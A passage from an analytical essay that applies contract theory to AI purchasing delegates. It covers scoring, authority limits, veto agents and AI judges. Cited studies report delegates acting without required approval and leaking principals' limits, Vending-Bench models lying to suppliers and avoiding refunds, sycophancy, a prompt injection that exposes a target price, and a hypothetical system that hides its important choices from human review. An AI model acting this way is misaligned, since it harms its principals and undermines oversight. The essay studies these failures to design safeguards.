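true gain ≥ [measured gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ

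If the proxy scores are normally distributed, picking from the best half raises the average proxy score by 0.80, and picking from the best tenth raises it by 1.75. With ρ = 0.8, picking from the best half guarantees a true gain of 0.25, while picking from the best tenth guarantees nothing. With ρ = 0.95, the best tenth guarantees 0.86. These are worst cases, and the likely gain is larger, but a firm with a mediocre proxy has a good reason to settle for the best half.

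The guarantee covers only behavior that resembles the past. If the firm has never bought a grade 0 seal, its records contain no evidence about how such a purchase would turn out, even if price predicted value well in past deals. A strict χ² penalty on the resulting deals would rule out that purchase.

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the model's choices of what to write next. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations those choices lead to. Changing "grade 2" to "grade 0" in one message hardly alters the wording of a long negotiation, but it changes which seals arrive. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, which included traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and language-model training, penalties on situations led to better true results than penalties on individual choices.

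When a developer uses such a penalty, the base policy is usually the model before reward training. The penalty preserves whatever tendency that model had to protect quality. If it had none, a firm would need a better base policy, such as one derived from its experienced buyers' deals.

### Tough sellers and agreeable delegates

A tough seller may take advantage of a delegate that bargains gently. Suppose such a seller gets double the earlier margin at any level of pressure, 2/*a* instead of 1/*a*. With *d* = 0.5, the buyer nets 14 at full pressure and at most 14.5 with muting, which it reaches at *a* = 0.67. Muting still helps, but by less than half as much as before, and the firm should mute less. If the seller can get four times the earlier margin, muting no longer helps.

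A target price is especially vulnerable if the seller discovers it, for example through a prompt injection like the one in the MIT competition. A seller who learns that the target is 19 has little reason to offer a grade 2 seal for less, even if its costs fall.

The extra margin can be worth paying if the firm orders repeatedly, because it can serve as the quality premium that keeps a seller honest when no court can verify the grade.

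An agreeable delegate causes the same difficulty as a tough seller, because either one gives the seller a larger margin at every level of pressure. Wang and Huang use their model to explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. If the people who rate answers can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, training rewards satisfaction too much and accuracy too little. A delegate with this habit might also try to please the seller, though their paper doesn't test that. Opus 4.8's expensive purchases in Vending-Bench suggest that not every capable model bargains too hard. A model that already concedes too much may need more pressure.

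Instructions to bargain gently might also change very little, like the aggressive instructions in Project Deal. Giving the model numbers, such as a delay cost or a budget, seems to affect its bargaining more. But Zhu and colleagues' buyers with larger budgets just paid more for the same products, like the seal buyer whose delegate has a *d* of zero. A firm can also enforce some kinds of muting outside the model, with ordinary software that ends the negotiation after a set number of rounds or accepts any offer that meets the target.

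## Which other remedies from contract theory carry over?

Weakening the incentive on price works only if something else already protects quality. A principal that can't count on that can instead measure more of the deal, restrict what the delegate may agree to, put a separate agent in charge of quality, reward long-run results, or ask someone to judge the work. Economists developed these remedies for people, and some depend on conditions that don't apply to software, such as owning property or having limited time.

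### Measuring more of the deal

Feltham and Xie (1994) studied when additional performance measures help in a multitask model. They call a measure *congruent* if it rewards each kind of effort in proportion to that effort's value to the principal. A single measure is rarely congruent, but several flawed measures can be congruent in combination.

Suppose the pump-seal suppliers can again send a technician on Sundays. The service is worth 5 per seal to the buyer, and each grade of durability is worth 8. The buyer has two measures:

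- an index of how reliably its pumps run, which rises by 1 for each grade and by 1 if the supplier provides the Sunday service
- a laboratory test, which rises by 1 for each grade and is unaffected by the service

If the score gives 8 points for each unit of the reliability index, the delegate values durability correctly but would pay up to 8 for a service worth 5. If the score instead gives 5 points for the index and 3 for the laboratory test, a durability grade earns 5 + 3 = 8 and the service earns 5, so both match their true values. In general, the principal needs about as many independent measures as there are terms to protect.

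None of this depends on a wage. Using more measures may even work better with an AI delegate than with a person, because the AI can apply fifty weights as easily as two. But the reliability index is available only after the pumps have run for a while, so it can inform only the next purchase.

Each new measure can also be gamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount an example from the economics literature in which a repair shop pays mechanics for completed repairs, and the mechanics start recommending repairs that customers don't need. Similarly, if the score rewards a long warranty, a supplier can offer five years and dispute every claim. If it rewards on-time delivery, the supplier can promise a later delivery date.

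Gaming can cancel out the whole gain from measuring a term. Suppose the delegate's score counts durability at its full value but relies on test samples that the supplier prepares. Adding *g* false grades to the test result costs the supplier 2*g*², the same as adding real ones, so the cheapest way to earn a high score is to add equal amounts of both. The buyer gets a grade 2 seal that tests as grade 4, pays 27 for it, and gains 9, the same as if the delegate had ignored durability. The buyer does best by giving the test half its full weight, which produces a real grade of 1, a price of 15 and a gain of 13. If faking were four times as expensive, the best weight would be 0.8 and the gain 15.4. A firm should therefore pay to make a test hard to fake before giving it much weight.

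*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scores AI buyers on more than price as they bargain over goods such as cameras and drones. The score combines the buyer's share of the possible gain, how far the price fell from the seller's first offer, and how closely the item resembled what the buyer wanted. To set the weights, the researchers asked 180 people to choose between pairs of negotiation transcripts. The resulting score predicted people's choices better than profit did, with an accuracy measure (AUC) of 0.80 against 0.68, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. People evidently cared about getting the right item as well as a low price.

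But the score checks whether the item is the right one by comparing text descriptions. "Pump seal, grade 2" and "pump seal, grade 0" differ by one character, so they would probably count as nearly the same product. Price also enters the score twice. If a camera costs the seller $350, the first asking price is $550 and the buyer is willing to pay $500, a further $10 off the price adds about 0.11 to the score. That is enough to make up for a 0.10 drop in similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

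The score also leaves out honesty. Oh and colleagues report that allowing deception raised the buyers' average score by 0.10 and the share of negotiations ending in a deal by 10.62 percentage points. Those figures seem to come from the wrong comparison, because they match the difference between multi-product and single-product markets that both allowed deception. In single-product markets, allowing deception raised the average score by 0.07 and barely changed the deal rate, and GPT-4o's score fell. This is weak evidence that lying raises the score, but the score would do nothing to discourage lying.

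The study does show that delegates can use a score with several parts. When the prompt explained the score and gave feedback on it, the buyers' average score rose from 1.16 to 1.58 in single-product negotiations against a Gemini seller. They began estimating the seller's costs and calculating their own gains instead of relying on tactics such as feigning disinterest, as they had under a standard prompt.

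### Limits on what the delegate may do

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain office rules as a way to encourage work by removing activities that compete with it. They assume that banning an activity is easier than rationing it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal calls more easily than a rule that limits them to 2% of the working day.

Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth 10 to the firm. Personal calls are worth 16 an hour to her at first, and their value falls steadily as she makes more. She stops when the value falls to α, the hourly commission she would earn by working, so her calls are worth (16 + α)/2 an hour on average. With a commission of 6, the average is 11, which is more than the lost work is worth, so the firm should allow the calls. On a fixed wage, α is 0 and the average is 8, so the firm should ban them.

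Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that an agent with stronger incentives should have more freedom. If performance is hard to measure, incentives should be weak and rules strict. A firm can also be right to ban an activity that is more valuable than one it allows, because the banned activity would tempt people to spend too long on it.

An AI delegate can agree to bad terms or use tactics that harm the principal, even though it doesn't make personal calls at work as an employee might. The principal can set a minimum grade or a price floor, ban invented rival quotes, or require approval for large deals. These limits remove options, so they work whether or not the delegate's time is limited.

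A delegate that counts only the price will buy exactly the minimum grade, so whoever sets the minimum decides the quality. Setting that minimum is difficult when needs vary. For example, if half of the firm's pumps are due for scrap next month, durability adds nothing to the value of those pumps' seals.

| Delegate's objective | Average gain with no minimum | Average gain with a minimum of grade 1 |
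|---|---|---|
| Price only | 9 | 11 |
| The buyer's full net gain, knowing each pump's future | 13 | 12 |

The minimum helps the delegate that optimizes only price but hinders the one with the better objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principle therefore carries over, and a delegate whose objective covers more of what the principal values should have more freedom.

A price floor is a poor substitute for a minimum grade. If the seller expects no further orders and nobody checks the seals, it will accept the higher price and still ship grade 0. But if the seller ships the promised grade to get future orders, a floor of 19 on grade 2 seals would protect the quality premium.

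In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested whether AI delegates respect limits on their authority. In one of the 252 situations, a delegate negotiates a $5,450 hospital bill. It may accept $2,650 or less on its own, must ask the patient before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more than $3,600. The other side follows a fixed bargaining formula and exploits anything the delegate reveals. Across 17 open models, delegates agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, and revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80%.

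Liu then tried three safeguards on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. They were a checklist of the delegate's duties, a long set of loyalty instructions from a different benchmark (PrincipalBench), and a *code guard*, which is ordinary software that checks binding steps before they take effect.

| Share of negotiations | No safeguard | Checklist | Loyalty instructions | Code guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a deal | 59% | 55% | 26% | 54% |
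| Deal worse than the principal's limit | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Acted without required approval | 12% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Revealed confidential information | 54% | 49% | 35% | 57% |
| Right outcome with no breach | 30% | 30% | 23% | 33% |

The code guard nearly eliminated unauthorized agreements and reduced the number of deals only slightly. It couldn't stop disclosures because it didn't read the delegate's messages. The loyalty instructions reduced disclosures but also cut the number of deals by more than half. A firm should therefore enforce limits with software where it can. It should expect less from written bans on tactics such as lying, which software can't easily detect.

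Liu did not test any models above 120 billion parameters or any of the leading commercial models, which may follow instructions better. The delegates also negotiated only one term, an amount of money. A guard can compare $2,700 with $2,650, but it can enforce a minimum grade only if someone supplies the actual grade.

Approval rules may also reveal how well aligned the delegate is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a badly aligned AI has more to lose from asking a person for a decision, because the person is more likely to overrule it. Consulting an engineer would hurt a delegate that wants grade 0 seals but not one that wants grade 2. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that a strategic system could ask often about harmless choices and avoid asking about the ones that matter.

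### A separate agent for quality

Firms can also divide the work between people. In a model with two identical employees and many small tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that only one employee should be responsible for each task. The tasks that are easiest to measure should go to one employee and the hardest to the other. The firm can then tie the first employee's pay strongly to results without drawing effort away from hard-to-measure work. The second employee has weaker incentives and a lighter workload. In a school, one teacher could drill basic skills for a bonus while another led discussions for a fixed salary.

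One reason to make a single employee responsible for each task is risk. If two employees share responsibility for a task, both their wages depend on the same noisy result, and the firm has to pay both for bearing that risk. This reason doesn't apply to software, which earns no wage.

Suppose a firm uses one AI delegate to bargain over price and another to check quality, with the power to veto any deal. The bargainer can't neglect the checking, because the other delegate does it. But the bargainer can still get a lower price by accepting a lower-grade seal, since the seller's costs link price and grade no matter how many agents the buyer uses. The firm therefore has to rely on the veto for protection. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge a similar problem in factories, where it may be impossible to separate producing a lot from producing it well.

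A veto agent that sees the true grade and rejects anything below 2 gets the buyer the best deal, a gain of 17. If it sees only the supplier's data sheet, the supplier can write "grade 2" on it and ship grade 0. Even if competition then lowers the price to 11, the buyer gains only 9, the same as with no veto. At the bank that paid loan officers for volume, reviewers and a committee similarly failed to prevent bad loans because the files looked fine.

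If the bargainer searches widely, a veto agent that makes only occasional mistakes can often let a bad offer through. Suppose the veto agent wrongly passes 10% of grade 0 seals. If the bargainer submits the ten cheapest offers in turn, all of them are grade 0, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the bargainer only has to start with the cheapest offer. The firm can reduce the problem by limiting the number of submissions or by testing a sample whenever an unusually cheap offer passes.

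The veto agent also needs the right objective. If its score penalizes bad seals but not lost deals, it gains nothing by approving an ordinary one. If it insisted on grade 4, the buyer's gain would be 9, the same as with no veto. The agent needs a rough estimate of what durability is worth, as does the engineer who writes a minimum specification. Using a different model for the veto may also help, since copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems.

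Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* offers some theoretical support for delegating measurement to a supervisor. He finds that this is better for the principal than investing in better measurement when the free measure is distorted enough. Price is a badly distorted measure for a maintenance contract, so a separate inspector may be worth having. But Thiele's model is about people and doesn't establish that an AI supervisor could see what a human one would.

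The closest evidence from AI is Liu's code guard, which also sat outside the bargaining model and blocked deals. It worked, but its task was much easier because it had the exact limit and the exact offer.

A separate agent could also protect secrets. In Liu's tests, a simple rule-based delegate lost the whole gain from bargaining when it added one sentence revealing its principal's limit. A firm could give the limit only to the agent that approves deals, so that the bargainer couldn't reveal it. A supplier might still infer the limit from which offers get rejected.

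### Giving the agent the long-run return

A delivery driver who owns her van has a reason to look after it that an employee lacks. Proposition 2 in Holmstrom and Milgrom is about this difference. The agent divides effort between producing output, which the firm can measure imperfectly, and maintaining an asset, whose change in value nobody can measure. Whoever owns the asset keeps that change in value.

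If the firm owns the van, any bonus per delivery leads the driver to neglect maintenance, so a fixed wage is best under conditions like the home contractor's. If the driver owns the van, as an independent contractor does, she should have strong incentives to make deliveries, because otherwise she would spend too much time on maintenance. Contracting is better than employment when the agent doesn't mind risk much, the asset's value is predictable, and the firm can measure output accurately.

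Fast-food chains fit this pattern. In studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what remained. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. This evidence for the theory is only suggestive, since people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job.

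Ownership alone gives an AI delegate no reason to protect a van's resale value, because the delegate gains nothing from that value unless someone puts it into its objective. Taken literally, Proposition 2 still favors ownership for the delegate, since an agent indifferent to risk achieves the first best when it owns the asset and receives the full value of its output.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat property rights as a kind of reward function. The AI equivalent of selling the firm to the agent is to reward the agent for everything the owner cares about. Since nobody can do that completely, they suggest adding information about a task's wider results to the reward. Designers could reward a system that labels photographs on a social network for user numbers, advertising revenue and staff retention, and penalize it for bad publicity. A deeply offensive label would probably reduce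 the reward on several of these measures, even if the designers had never thought of it.

A purchasing delegate could similarly learn from the total cost of running the pumps, including stoppages. This would count durability without anyone having to define it. But the effect of one purchase is hard to separate from everything else that changes the total. Buying grade 0 at 11 instead of grade 2 at 19 costs the firm 8 per seal. If other causes make the yearly cost of a pump vary with a standard deviation of 80, a firm would need about 1,600 purchases of each kind to detect the difference reliably. A very large buyer might have that many, but the results would arrive a year late. Company profit would be a far noisier measure.

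An owner's return also excludes losses that fall on other people. The models in Vending-Bench pursued a year-end bank balance, which is close to a shopkeeper's profit, and some of them lied to suppliers and avoided refunds. A longer horizon would have given them more reason to treat repeat customers well, but no reason to avoid harming third parties, such as people who live near a supplier's plant.

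The company that provides the delegate can own things and pay for damage, so Proposition 2 applies more naturally to it than to the delegate. Suppose a provider earns 10% of whatever its delegate takes off the price. The switch from grade 2 to grade 0 earns it 0.80 per seal. If it also had to pay 10% of the value of the lost durability, it would owe 1.60 and would have a good reason to build a better delegate. But it would pay only for losses the buyer could prove, and if the buyer could prove less than half, the provider would still profit from the worse seals. A small provider may also dislike risk, which is the problem that made Holmstrom and Milgrom hesitate to give an agent ownership.

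Liability to the buyer doesn't cover harm to others either. Zhang and Xu consider certification to address the risks agents create for platforms and third parties. An agent that meets verifiable standards, such as keeping records that auditors can check, gets protected access to a user's online account, while the platform may exclude agents that don't meet them. In their illustrative simulations, this does better than giving either the platform or the user full control. Purchasing delegates could be certified too, but a certificate can cover only what an auditor can verify. That might include whether a delegate kept its messages, but not whether it bought durable seals.

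### Asking someone to judge the work

A manager may know that an employee did well in ways that no formula captures. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies firms that combine a formula with a bonus based on such judgments. The bonus can offset distortions in the formula, but it is a relational contract, so the employee has to trust the firm to pay it.

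A good formula can undermine that trust by giving the firm a good fallback, and Baker and colleagues show that subjective bonuses may then become impossible. But in the working-paper version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) explain that a more accurate formula can also make the whole relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more reason to keep its word.

Neither effect matters much for training an AI delegate, because the developer loses nothing by giving a high rating and so has no reason to withhold one that the delegate earned. The remedy then depends on what the raters know and want.

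The principal's own rating reflects the right interests but is often based on too little information. On the day of signing, a purchasing manager can see the price but not how long the seals will last. Even a rating that reflects only a quarter of durability's value would raise the buyer's gain from 9 to 12.50. A maintenance engineer who rates the purchase six months later would know more. However, Project Deal suggests that people can fail to notice even a poor price. Delegates can also learn to write reassuring reports.

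A firm can ask the seller to rate the delegate, because the seller knows how the delegate behaved during the negotiation, including whether it made threats. But the seller also prefers high prices. If its ratings carry enough weight, the delegate can raise its score by paying more than necessary, and the seller can offer a good rating in exchange for a concession. The firm can limit this by asking about specific conduct instead of general satisfaction, and by preventing the two sides from bargaining over the ratings.

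Another AI model can read every transcript cheaply. Oh and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 to compare negotiations in which the buyer had received scores as feedback with those that used a standard prompt. It usually preferred the ones with feedback, choosing them 70% to 83% of the time in most markets. The judge's agreement with the scores is weaker support than it seems, because it read the same conversations and considered similar things: the outcome, the budget and the product's features. It never saw a product in use. An AI judge may also miss the same problems as the delegate or be manipulated by a prompt injection. For the main results, Liu used fixed checks on each negotiation's record instead of an AI judge, but those checks couldn't identify every false claim a delegate made to the other side.

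The table compares these remedies with muting, scoring rules and relational contracts. Its last column rates the evidence for AI delegates, which is often weaker than the evidence for people.

| Remedy | What it relied on in people | AI counterpart | Verdict | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More measures | Pay that responds to each measure | More terms in the score | Carries over in part; suppliers can game weak measures | Moderate for choosing the right item, weak for hidden quality |
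| Minimums and approval limits | Limited time, and bans that are easy to enforce | Software that blocks forbidden deals | Carries over if the software can check the term | Moderate for money limits, weak for quality |
| Banned tactics | Fear of punishment | Written instructions | Carries over in part | Weak; one model tested |
| Separate jobs | Effort that one person can't shift to another's task | A price bargainer and a quality agent with a veto | Carries over in part; the veto agent must see the real quality | Weak |
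| Ownership by the agent | A wish to keep the asset's value | None | Fails | Follows from the model |
| Long-run rewards | An owner's concern for later returns | Training on later results | Carries over in part; slow and noisy | Weak |
| Provider liability | Money to lose | The developer pays for bad deals | Carries over in part, for provable losses | Theory only |
| Subjective evaluation | Trust that the firm will pay the bonus | Ratings by people or models | Carries over in part; trust matters less, the rater's knowledge more | Weak to moderate |
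| Muting | Willingness to do unrewarded work | Less pressure on price | Carries over in part; needs some care for quality | Moderate in language-model training, weak in bargaining |
| Scoring rules | Suppliers who respond to the formula | The formula as the delegate's objective | Carries over for quality the buyer can check | Weak, though strong for human buyers |
| Relational contracts | Concern for future business | Later orders and quality in the objective | Carries over in part | Weak |
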